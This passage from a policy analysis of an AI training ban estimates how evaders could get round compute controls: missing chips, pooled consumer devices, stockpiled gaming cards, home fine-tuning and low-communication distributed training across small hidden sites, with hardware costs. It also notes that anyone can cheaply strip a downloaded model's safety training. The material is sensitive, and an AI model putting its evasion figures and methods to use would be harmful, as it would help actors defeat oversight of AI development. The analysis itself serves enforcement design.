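If a fixed percentage of chips goes missing, the danger grows with the stock. To keep the loss at 300,000 chips out of 50 million, the authorities would have to find 99.4 percent. No realistic search could push the missing computation below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which about 80 H100s can reach in a year. Getting below it would mean finding all but one chip in every 250,000 of the 2025 stock.

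These totals are an upper bound for a covert project, which could reach them only if it controlled all the missing chips and could run them as a single cluster. If the chips belong to thousands of unconnected owners, most of whom simply failed to fill in a form, the danger is far smaller.

### How long do the chips last?

Missing chips eventually wear out, which would help a ban that also stopped production. Epoch puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 3 to 6 years, though it says the exact figure is controversial. Over that time, 330,000 H100-equivalents could perform between 1.2×10^28 and 2.5×10^28 FLOP if they all kept working.

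A covert project might keep its chips running for longer than a company would. Companies often retire a chip because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, even though the old one may still work. A project that couldn't buy replacements wouldn't have that reason to retire its chips, and it could use parts from failed servers for repairs. A ban lasting decades would probably outlast most of today's chips, but hidden ones might still be in use after six years.

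Retirements have hardly affected total computing power so far because the stock of chips has grown so fast. If the stock grows 2.6-fold every year, chips more than three years old make up less than 6 percent of its computing power. Epoch believes many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Its data do not show how many of the rest were resold, dismantled or destroyed.

Losing even a few percent of chips through careless disposal would exceed the 1.5 percent that Plan A allows for, so the authorities could lose track of as many chips this way as through deliberate hiding. If production stopped, all existing chips would reach retirement age within about six years, and an owner who wanted to keep some could report them as scrapped. The authorities would need to see the chips destroyed before removing them from their records.

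## How much computing power is in ordinary computers, consoles and phones?

Billions of people own a phone, a laptop or a games console. Together, the world's ordinary devices have more than half as much theoretical computing power as its AI chips. Very little of that would help anyone train a large model, and the most useful part is in a fairly small number of gaming graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to further research whether the chips in ordinary devices could be used to break an agreement at all.

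### A rough count

In a steady market, the number of devices in use is about annual sales multiplied by how long people keep them. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, puts shipments of desktop graphics cards at 44.8 million for 2025. If cards last six years on average, about 270 million are in use. Nvidia puts the number of computers with its newer RTX cards at just over 100 million. A middle figure of 200 million, including gaming laptops, seems reasonable.

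The same method works for other computers. Peddie's *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (2026) counts 61.4 million PC processors in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the six-year total is almost 1.5 billion computers, or about 1.25 billion without the gaming machines.

The console and phone counts in the table, and all the speeds, are round assumptions. Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, and brackets show low and high values.

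| Device | In use | Speed of each | Typical memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics cards | 200 million (100–300 million) | 50 (40–80) | 8–16 GB | 10 million (4–24 million) |
| Other laptops and desktops | 1.25 billion (1–1.4 billion) | 5 (2–10) | 8–32 GB, shared with other programs | 6 million (2–14 million) |
| Consoles | 150 million (100–200 million) | 15 (10–20) | 10–16 GB, shared | 2 million (1–4 million) |
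| Phones | 5 billion (4–6 billion) | 2 (0.5–5) | 4–12 GB, shared | 10 million (2–30 million) |
| Total | 6.6 billion | | | 29 million (9–73 million) |

For gaming cards, the calculation is:

- 200 million × 50 trillion = 10^22 operations per second
- 10^22 ÷ 989 trillion = about 10 million H100-equivalents

The total would be as low as 9 million or as high as 73 million only if every assumption were wrong in the same direction, so the true total is probably well inside that range. The estimate for phones is the least certain, because most phones are much slower than the expensive models whose speeds manufacturers advertise.

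The central estimate is 29 million H100-equivalents, nearly 60 percent of the 50 million projected for AI chips today. It is also about 40 times the computing power that the authorities would miss if they failed to find 1.5 percent of those AI chips. But it is spread over 6.6 billion devices, most of them phones. Gaming cards make up only 3 percent of the devices but hold about a third of the computing power.

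### Two published estimates

The AI Futures Project estimates in Plan A that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports this figure without showing the calculation. The post argues that the Chinese government might barely be able to enlist that many machines, but could not do it secretly.

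The figure seems about right, based on the table's central estimate. Between 5 and 10 percent of the total is 1.4 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, these devices would perform between 5×10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, five to ten times the loosest of the proposed training limits. Even if nine-tenths of that were wasted because the devices are hard to link, they would still perform between 5×10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

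However, the percentage depends on which devices the cheat uses. Five to 10 percent of all phones and computers is more than 300 million machines. About 30 million to 60 million gaming cards would provide the same raw computing power, and the industry ships roughly that many in a year. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore buy gaming cards and ignore phones, but it would struggle to hide the purchase of so many.

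The other estimate comes from Hazy Research, a laboratory at Stanford University. In November 2025, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, argued that local devices could add 30 to 40 percent to America's capacity for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. They compared 8-bit speeds:

- 70 million computers × 150 trillion = 1.05×10^22 operations per second
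- 14 million AI chips × 2,000 trillion = 2.8×10^22 operations per second
- 1.05 ÷ 2.8 = 38 percent

The 70 million computers consist of about 40 million recent Macs, 20 to 25 million computers with RTX cards and 10 to 15 million others with built-in AI circuits. The figure leaves out phones, tablets and consoles. The average of 150 trillion is a rough guess, and halving it would halve the total of about 5.3 million H100-equivalents. Still, that total is not far from the 4 million that the United States would have if it owned a quarter of the gaming cards and other computers in the table.

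The Plan A percentage is a share of the world's devices, all working on one training run, while the Stanford percentage compares American computers with American data centres and does not require the computers to work together. A laptop can answer its owner's question without contacting any other laptop, so the inference capacity of separate laptops can be added together. In training, every update to the model depends on what all the machines have learned so far, so they must keep exchanging results. The local devices in the Stanford proposal would also run small models and leave the hardest questions to data centres. Dunnmon and colleagues report that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) correctly answered 88.7 percent of one-off questions. This result matters if a ban tries to restrict the use of existing models, but it is little evidence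 of whether laptops could train a new one.

The Stanford figure is also out of date. The 14 million AI chips match the American share of Epoch AI's world total at the end of 2025. If the world total is now 50 million and the American share hasn't changed, the same computers would add only about 15 percent.

This gap should keep widening, because consumer hardware improves and sells much more slowly than AI chips do. Astral Codex Ten projects that, at current rates, the computing power of consumer hardware will not double until the mid-2030s. An economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner. Plan A says governments might have to cap or redesign consumer chips once that computing power has doubled.

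### Why raw speed is misleading

Memory is the most obvious limit. Training a model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter, its latest correction and the running records that guide the next correction. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for about 5 billion parameters, while a gaming card with 8 GB has room for half a billion. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so training a single copy would fill 134 H100s or more than 1,300 of these gaming cards, not counting the space needed for training data.

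Cards with 8 GB are still the most common kind. Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, surveys its users' computers every month. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), a Hungarian report on the November survey, gives these shares:

| Graphics memory | Share of surveyed computers |
|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35 percent |
| 12 GB | 21 percent |
| 16 GB | 17 percent |
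| 24 GB | 2.3 percent |

These shares can jump for reasons unrelated to what people own. When 16 GB cards appeared to take the lead in the summer, Lilly (2026) suggested in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* that the change might be an anomaly in the data. Steam users also care more about graphics than most people do, so the average computer is weaker than the average one in the survey.

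Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, matters as much as memory size. When a typical small model serves a single user, the chip has to read all the model's parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If the model has 8 billion parameters compressed to 4 GB, an H100, which reads about 3,350 GB per second, could produce at most 840 tokens per second. An RTX 5070, the most common card in the November survey, reads 672 GB per second and could produce at most about 170. A good phone reads perhaps 70 GB per second and could produce at most about 17. The H100's lead over the phone is even larger in raw computing speed, but bandwidth sets the limit for this job. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips, because FLOP per second alone is a poor guide.

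The connections between ordinary devices fall much further short of data center hardware than the devices themselves do. H100s in the same server can exchange about 900 GB per second, about 180,000 times as much as a home internet connection that uploads 40 megabits (0.005 GB) per second. One round of corrections for a model with a billion parameters is about 2 GB, which would take nearly seven minutes to upload from a house and about two thousandths of a second to send between H100s in a server. Methods for pooling distant machines are designed mainly to reduce the amount of data sent.

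Small devices also can't get rid of much heat. The technology newsletter *Ignore Previous Directions* puts the peak power of a high-end phone near 15 watts, enough to make it very hot, and that of an average laptop at about 65 watts. An H100 can draw 700 watts all day because its server has powerful fans or liquid cooling. A phone training a model around the clock would soon slow down to avoid overheating, so it could run at its advertised speed only in short bursts.

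Gaming cards have better cooling, but they use a lot of electricity. A card that draws 250 watts for 50 trillion operations per second uses about seven times as much energy per operation as an H100. Matching the raw speed of 1,000 H100s would take almost 20,000 such cards and about 5 megawatts.

### Gaming cards as a substitute for AI chips

Someone who put thousands of good gaming cards in one building, with proper cooling and a fast network, could avoid many of these problems. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied whether China might do this to get around American export controls. Its paper, *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, simulated the stockpiling of gaming cards up to 2035. The paper appeared before OpenAI released GPT-5, so its forecast is partly out of date.

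The study has three scenarios. In the baseline, Chinese buyers legally import as many cards as they can without provoking tighter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the United States largely succeeded in holding back Chinese chipmaking and did not change its policy on gaming cards. In the massive investment scenario, which serves as an upper bound, the buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible because the American government would react. In the improved enforcement scenario, the buyers have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of their cards.

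A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and better enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds. IAPS judged this to be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, and to train a model within five years using as much computation as was then expected for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the leading companies, but under a ban that would be unnecessary. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2×10^25 FLOP, 20 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

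IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times faster than high-end gaming cards in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. The cards cost less than a tenth as much. At 2025 speeds, a dollar would therefore buy more than three times as much training if spent on cards, before counting the extra servers, networking and electricity. These speed comparisons apply only to the best cards, which are several times faster than the average card in the table.

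When IAPS wrote, news reports already described Chinese workshops that added memory to gaming cards and rebuilt them for data centres, and resellers who were stockpiling the cards. IAPS expected any larger effort to depend on how easily Chinese companies could get AI chips in other ways, including smuggling.

Since then, smuggling has proved a very effective way to get data-centre chips into China. At three gaming cards to one data-centre chip, a million high-end gaming cards would do the work of about 330,000 data-centre chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought twice that much computing power into the country by the end of 2025. Buyers who can get data-centre chips have less reason to settle for gaming cards.

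Gaming cards have also become scarcer. Peddie attributes a fall in shipments in the third quarter of 2026 to the cost of memory, as AI demand used up the supply and raised prices beyond what many buyers would pay. The forecast for 2028 is 33.6 million cards, a quarter fewer than in 2025. Meanwhile, shipments of data-centre graphics processors rose 29 percent in one quarter, to 3.75 million.

A ban could reverse these incentives. If the authorities registered every AI chip and stopped the smuggling, gaming cards would be the best hardware that anyone could still buy without scrutiny. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) plays down this risk because there are probably too few cards to build such a stockpile, and a buyer who took a large share of them would become obvious. That seems right for a project trying to rival the leading AI companies,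 but less so for one trying to pass 10^24 FLOP. About 80 top gaming cards, or 320 average ones, match the raw speed of 16 H100s, the registration limit in the MIRI draft. A small business could buy 80 without anyone noticing, so it matters a great deal whether the drafters' definition of an AI chip includes gaming cards.

### What one home computer can do

The performance of the best AI models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. One of Google's small Gemma 4 models runs entirely on a phone. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, rates it as equal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of mid-2024. The comparison relies heavily on a test of short programming tasks, so it is weak evidence about other abilities.

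Some home computers can run much larger models. medallurgy reports in *The Inference Shift* that a $5,600 Mac Studio can run DeepSeek-V3. At four bits per parameter, that model takes up about 336 GB, far more than any gaming card can hold. A Mac can come close to holding it because its processor and graphics circuits share one large pool of memory, but at that price the owner would probably have to compress the model further and accept worse answers. A ban on training such models would not stop people who have already downloaded DeepSeek-V3 from running it at home.

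Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, is also within reach. The usual method at home is to compress the model, leave its original parameters fixed and train a small set of extra ones. A 30-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up about 15 GB, so it fits on a top gaming card with 32 GB. Such a card performs about 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 80 trillion at 40 percent utilisation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so 10 million pieces, about as much text as in 100 books, would take:

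- 6 × 30 billion × 10 million = 1.8×10^18 FLOP
- 1.8×10^18 ÷ 80 trillion = 22,500 seconds, or about six hours

The MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, more than 50,000 times as much. A limit on computation therefore can't stop someone from removing a downloaded model's safety training at home. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also predicts that malicious people will still be able to fine-tune and run models on gaming cards.

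Training a model from scratch is much harder. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and often becomes incoherent after a few paragraphs. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. Training a model of GPT-2's size this way would take 2.7×10^20 FLOP, or 39 days on the same card. The card performs about 2.5×10^21 FLOP in a year, so it would need four years to reach the range that the MIRI draft monitors, 400 years to reach the prohibited level and 1,200 years to train DeepSeek-V3.

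### How long would old devices last?

A firmware mandate for new consumer devices would not change existing ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers it impractical to recall consumer graphics cards that people already own, and doubts that restrictions on them would justify the cost. So the old devices would probably disappear only as people stopped using them.

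The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, which means that a device has the same chance of going out of use every year, however old it is. If the average device lasts *m* years, the share that remains after *t* years is:

share remaining = e^(−t/m)

If devices last six years on average, half are gone after about four years, but the rest take a long time to disappear.

| Years after the mandate | Six-year mean life | Ten-year mean life |
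|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 percent | 61 percent |
| 10 | 19 percent | 37 percent |
| 20 | 4 percent | 14 percent |

If gaming cards last six years on average, those that now add up to 10 million H100-equivalents would still provide about 1.9 million after ten years. The formula behind this estimate assumes that devices fail at a constant rate, but few people throw away a computer in its first two years, and parts such as fans and batteries wear out with age. The formula therefore probably removes devices too quickly at first and leaves too many at the end. Its estimate that 4 percent remain after 20 years deserves much less confidence than its estimate that 43 percent remain after five.

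The mandate would lengthen the lives of old devices. People usually replace a working computer because a new one is better. If new graphics cards could not do some things that old ones could, some owners would keep their old cards, and others would sell them instead of leaving them in a drawer. Higher resale prices would also make repairs worthwhile, as Chinese workshops that add memory to gaming cards already show. If the mean life rose from six years to ten, almost twice as many devices would remain after a decade. The buyers willing to pay the most would include people trying to evade the ban, so they could end up with a growing share of the exempt cards even as the total number fell.

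Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires a TPM 2.0, a security component that stores keys and start-up measurements and can support attestation. Many older computers lack one or fail the other hardware requirements, so they don't officially qualify for the upgrade from Windows 10, for which free support ended in October 2025.

In November 2026, five years after Windows 11 was released, 73.2 percent of the computers in the Steam survey ran it and 93.6 percent ran some version of Windows, according to HardverFokusz.hu, so 20.4 percent ran an older version. Windows 11 gained 0.66 percentage points that month. If it kept up that pace and gained only from older versions, it would replace the last of them in mid-2029, nearly eight years after its release. If 20.4 percent of all the world's PCs also ran an older version, that would be about 300 million machines. The true number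 may well be higher, because gamers tend to replace their computers sooner than offices do.

The formula predicts that 43 percent of computers would by now predate Windows 11, which was released in October 2021. That is about twice the 22 percent still running an older version. The gap doesn't refute the formula, because many computers sold before the release already met the Windows 11 requirements, and some owners have bypassed the check. Other owners could upgrade but haven't, so the 22 percent is only an indirect measure of how many cannot.

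People who do move often keep their old parts. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers*, from November 2026, says they are probably not rushing to buy new hardware and cites the continued popularity of the RTX 3060, a card from early 2021. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) confirms that this card was the most common in October, before the RTX 5070 overtook it again in November. Microsoft's rule also gave people a reason to replace their old computers, which stopped receiving free security updates, whereas a firmware mandate would give people a reason to keep theirs, because older computers would not have the restrictions.

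## Could many small machines be pooled for one large training run?

Distributed training means training one model on machines in different places that exchange updates over ordinary networks. It already works with data-centre chips, at about half the computation that the MIRI draft prohibits. According to a MIRI study, a determined developer could go well past that limit using only small sites. Phones and laptops are much less suitable for this kind of training.

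### Why training normally needs fast links

In the simplest kind of large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each group computes how the parameters should change to predict its text better. The groups then average these changes and apply the average to every copy. No group can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so one group with a slow connection delays all the others.

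Data centres avoid this problem with very fast links. Even between separate servers, these carry tens of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second:

- 671 billion parameters × 32 bits × 2 (sending and receiving) ÷ 60 million bits per second = about 8 days per step
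- 235,000 steps × 8 days = about 5,000 years

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023. The method trains copies of a model separately for a while, letting them diverge, and then synchronizes them.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for many steps, without contacting the others.
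3. Each site subtracts the parameters it started with from the ones it has now. The difference is its update.
4. The sites exchange their updates, average them and add the average to the shared model.
5. Every site takes the new shared model and starts again.

If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less data. Douillard and colleagues found that this made the model only slightly worse, but the model gets worse as more sites are added. Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If that trend held up to 10,000 sites, they would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

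Compression cuts the traffic further. SparseLoCo, which is based on DiLoCo, divides an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The site saves what it left out and adds it to the next update, so small corrections can still be sent later.

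With 30 steps between exchanges, the two savings together cut data transfer by a factor of about 4,400. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the 5,000 years of data transfer would become a little over one year. Other versions of DiLoCo avoid much of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while the chips continue training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces waiting and makes the run less sensitive to failed connections by letting the copies differ slightly after each exchange.

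### The largest completed run

The largest distributed training run publicly known to have been completed over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens using SparseLoCo. The run took roughly 4.8×10^23 FLOP, just under half of the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24.

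Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and the organisers paid participants through a blockchain. Software tested whether each update improved the model and chose up to 20 updates per round. On average, about 17 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

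Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, far more than an ordinary home user has. That is about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the MIRI draft would let anyone hold without registering.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2, but did worse on some tests of common sense. Covenant-72B was trained on only about half as much text, but Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models also differed in their data and training recipes, so the comparison can't show whether spreading out the training made the model worse.

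Attempts to train models larger than Covenant-72B have not got as far. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports training a model with 100 billion parameters across five American data centres. To save money, the company training it stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text that Covenant-72B read. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far larger run in May on the network that had produced Covenant-72B. A finished model from that network, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, has only 10 billion parameters.

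### What could hidden sites achieve?

Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether someone could use distributed training to break a ban. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a well-funded developer who divides AI chips among small sites, each within the draft's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second. The developer has about two years to finish the training run while authorities actively search for the sites.

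The time limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth attempting:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

If hardware, software and spending are all growing quickly, a project that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake one that is already running. At recent growth rates, the longest worthwhile training run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a ban, hardware would improve by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent and spending by 3 percent, which raises the limit to 740 days. A stricter halt to research would make even longer runs worthwhile.

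The simulator starts with the operations that the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor, which is itself the product of up to four others:

- **Time between exchanges.** Copies that train separately for longer drift further apart. This costs about 2 to 10 percent.
- **Compression.** Sending rough updates costs about 1 percent.
- **Number of copies.** This is usually the largest loss, and leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the computation's value. Two copies may find different good solutions whose average is worse than either, as the midpoint between two valleys may be on a hill. Larger models seem to suffer less from this.
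- **Splitting the model.** If a model is too big for one site, several sites can each hold part of it. They then have to send intermediate results to each other in compressed form, which loses some accuracy.

The result is the amount of computation that a single data centre would need to do the same job, and the study's headline costs are based on these figures. A second adjustment accounts for models that are too small for the amount of training they receive. The table gives the results for three thresholds: the MIRI limit and the levels at which the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, add duties. Dividing the study's results by its efficiency factors gives the number of operations the chips would actually perform.

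| Target | Small sites | Cost of hardware | Operations performed | After losses from distribution | After adjusting for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6×10^24 | 1.3×10^24 | 1.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 2.7×10^25 | 1.0×10^25 | 6.4×10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5×10^26 | 1.0×10^26 | 2.1×10^25 |

The first row is unsurprising, since the drafters had already calculated that one small site could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years if it used its chips well. The second is more worrying, because an evader could train a model with more than six times the compute limit for $31 million, which many companies could afford. That run would take only 544 H100-equivalents, whereas Plan A expects the authorities to miss hundreds of thousands. Even the largest run would need only about 75,000. The costs cover the chips, servers and networking, but not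 buildings, electricity, staff or the effort of buying the equipment in secret.

### Why the larger runs fall short

Limited memory at each site wastes much of the compute in the two larger runs. In basic DiLoCo, every site holds a whole copy of the model, so adding sites speeds up training but does not make room for a bigger model. The developer therefore ends up training a small model on far more text than is efficient. In the 10^25 FLOP run, a model with 160 billion parameters receives seven times the ideal amount of text for its size. A single data centre could have trained a larger, equally good model with 6.4×10^24 FLOP.

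In the 10^26 run, the excess is 51-fold. The developer would spend over 120 times as much as on the 10^25 run for 3.3 times the useful computation, a total roughly equal to outside estimates for GPT-4's training. The simulator lets the model span two sites, but the links between them are so slow that, by the study's figures, the chips would do useful work at only about 3 percent of their peak speed, compared with about 40 percent in the two smaller runs.

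Rahman thinks the adjustment is too large where the excess is modest. Companies often overtrain small models on purpose, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. That might justify some of the loss in the 10^25 run, but hardly a 51-fold excess.

The 10^26 run would also need more than 200 trillion tokens of text, assuming 2.5×10^26 operations, 180 billion parameters and six operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion. Rahman estimates that the run would need tens of trillions and acknowledges that the study ignores the effect of repeating data, which would make the model somewhat worse.

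### How far the study extrapolates

Covenant-72B appeared after Rahman had built the first version of the simulator, so it was a useful test. That version assumed that sites could compress their updates 16-fold. Training Covenant-72B involved 146-fold compression with little apparent loss of quality, and Rahman then raised the simulator's assumption to 150-fold.

Lidin and colleagues report Covenant-72B's 70-second pauses for connections that upload at no more than 110 megabits per second. But even after 146-fold compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to upload at that speed. Some participants may have had faster connections, which would make Covenant-72B weaker evidence of what can be trained over 100-megabit connections.

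A slow connection raises the cost sharply only when it is very slow. For the 10^25 run, the simulated hardware costs $12.9 million at 1,000 megabits per second, $31 million at 100 and $2.8 billion at 10. It costs $31 million at the average American broadband speed and $34 million at the average Chinese speed. Limiting bandwidth would therefore work only if governments drastically slowed ordinary connections, which Rahman considers politically unrealistic.

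The simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. The 10^24 result is fairly close to what people have done, since it requires about twice Covenant-72B's computation and far fewer sites than Covenant-72B used. The 10^25 result requires about 20 times Covenant-72B's computation and twice as many copies as the experiments tested. The 10^26 result depends on thousands of sites working together, which nobody has tried. Rahman is confident that distributed training can pass the legal thresholds but considers the figures above 10^26 substantially uncertain. For very large networks that split the model among many sites, pessimistic assumptions about compression would halve the adjusted result.

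An evader might also be unwilling to train for two years, because a longer run gives the authorities more time to find the sites. Rahman argues that six months would still be enough to pass the thresholds. That would take more hardware, since the two sites in the table would reach only about a third of 10^24 FLOP in that time.

### Volunteers and evaders

Epoch AI agrees that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but doubts that decentralised developers will gather enough computing power to match the frontier this decade. When it published this forecast in December 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around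 mid-2031.

Epoch AI judged whether such growth could last by looking at other projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 operations per second, enough for about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network consists of about $30 billion of equipment, and AI hardware worth that much could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Based on these comparisons, Epoch thinks the rapid growth could continue for three to six years. The 2026 runs suggest slower growth, because at 20-fold a year somebody should by now have finished a run much bigger than Covenant-72B.

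This forecast and Rahman's study are compatible because they concern different groups. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training that relies on community contributions. Epoch asks whether a community can keep up with companies that build enormous data centres, while Rahman's evader buys all the hardware and only has to exceed a legal limit.

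The forecast is less reassuring under a ban, because pooled machines should then be compared with the training limit rather than with frontier training runs. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could exceed the MIRI limit 20-fold in 100 days. But community projects recruit in public and publish their progress, which would be difficult if the training were illegal, so a secret project run by one company or government seems the greater danger.

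Further training of a finished model is easier to spread across many machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and then learns from the attempts that went well. Different machines can generate these attempts with little contact, even if their copies of the model are slightly out of date. Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, coordinated more than 800 machines this way to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. A ban therefore could not easily rely on slow connections to enforce its separate limit on further training.

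### Gaming cards, laptops and phones

Rahman's small sites are rooms full of AI chips with one owner, fast links inside each room and over a terabyte of memory. Billions of ordinary devices have none of these advantages. Cruz points out that when every participant holds the whole model, the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. Ordinary devices can join a large run only if the model is divided among them, and then they have to communicate constantly.

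Avraham and colleagues showed that consumer graphics cards can be pooled for a large training run. In 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them using such cards, trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. The system split the model into seven stages and compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. The system was 63 percent as efficient as a group of H100s in one place. Participants joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the software routed work around the missing machines.

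With 8.6 billion parameters, Pluralis-8B took about 2.6×10^22 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would monitor a training run of that size, but the same group would need more than four years to reach the prohibited level. About 13,000 similar contributors could reach that level in 40 days if the system worked equally well with that many contributors, which nobody has shown.

Phones are a much worse prospect. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) estimates that a phone can usually spare around 512 MB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of Pluralis-8B would need about 270 phones and one of DeepSeek-V3 about 21,000, with no room left for working data. Phone owners would also move around, lose their signal and close the program to save battery.

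*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed hardware and unreliable networks as still unsolved problems at large scale, even for universities with proper graphics processors. Slow machines delay fast ones, and machines that use different number formats can introduce unnoticed errors. The paper's own experiments between universities used models of at most one billion parameters. A secret project would also have to recruit thousands of strangers without any of them reporting it.

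### Limiting memory as well as speed

The MIRI draft already prohibited linking small sites for a forbidden training run, but the rule was hard to enforce because the owner of any unregistered site that inspectors found could say it was working alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls this a loophole and changes the definition so that a group of chips would need registering if it exceeded 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data.

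Some AI chips have much more memory relative to their speed than the H100. A site that uses them can hold a larger model while staying below the limit on computing power, and so avoid much of the waste from overtraining. Rahman estimates that a memory limit would cut the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The evader would then have to overtrain a smaller model or split a larger one between sites that communicate slowly.

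Matching the original quality would take about five times as many sites, all needing equipment and maintenance. The limit would also raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about 50 percent, to roughly $46 million. MIRI had earlier said the cost would nearly double.

But the limit would not change the cost of the 10^24 and 10^26 runs in the table, because the hardware the simulator selected for them already has exactly 1,280 GB per site. It would mainly affect runs between those sizes, where large memories help the evader most. An extra $15 million would not stop a government, or even a rich company, though the additional sites would give investigators more chances to find one.

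The memory limit would place little burden on everyone else. A typical research workstation has four to eight chips, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, half the limit. Rahman's version of the limit doesn't count the type of memory used in gaming cards. That spares film studios and other businesses with rooms full of graphics cards, but it also means the limit wouldn't stop an evader from stockpiling gaming cards.

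## Can reprogrammable or home-made chips replace AI chips?

Someone who cannot buy AI chips could reprogram chips meant for other purposes or try to make their own. Reprogrammable chips work on a small scale. Matching the raw speed of 16 H100s, the registration limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 420 high-end reprogrammable cards, which cost roughly eight times as much as the H100s. Making chips from scratch is hopeless for amateurs and university laboratories, but much less so for anyone who can use a commercial fab (a factory that makes chips), even one with technology from 2001.

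### How an FPGA works

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small components that the owner can connect in different ways, whereas an ordinary processor's circuits are fixed at manufacture. The Alveo V80, a high-end card that AMD sells for $9,495, has 2.6 million logic tables. Each table is a tiny memory that stores the output for every combination of its inputs. Six inputs have 64 combinations, so a 64-bit table can imitate any circuit with six inputs and one output.

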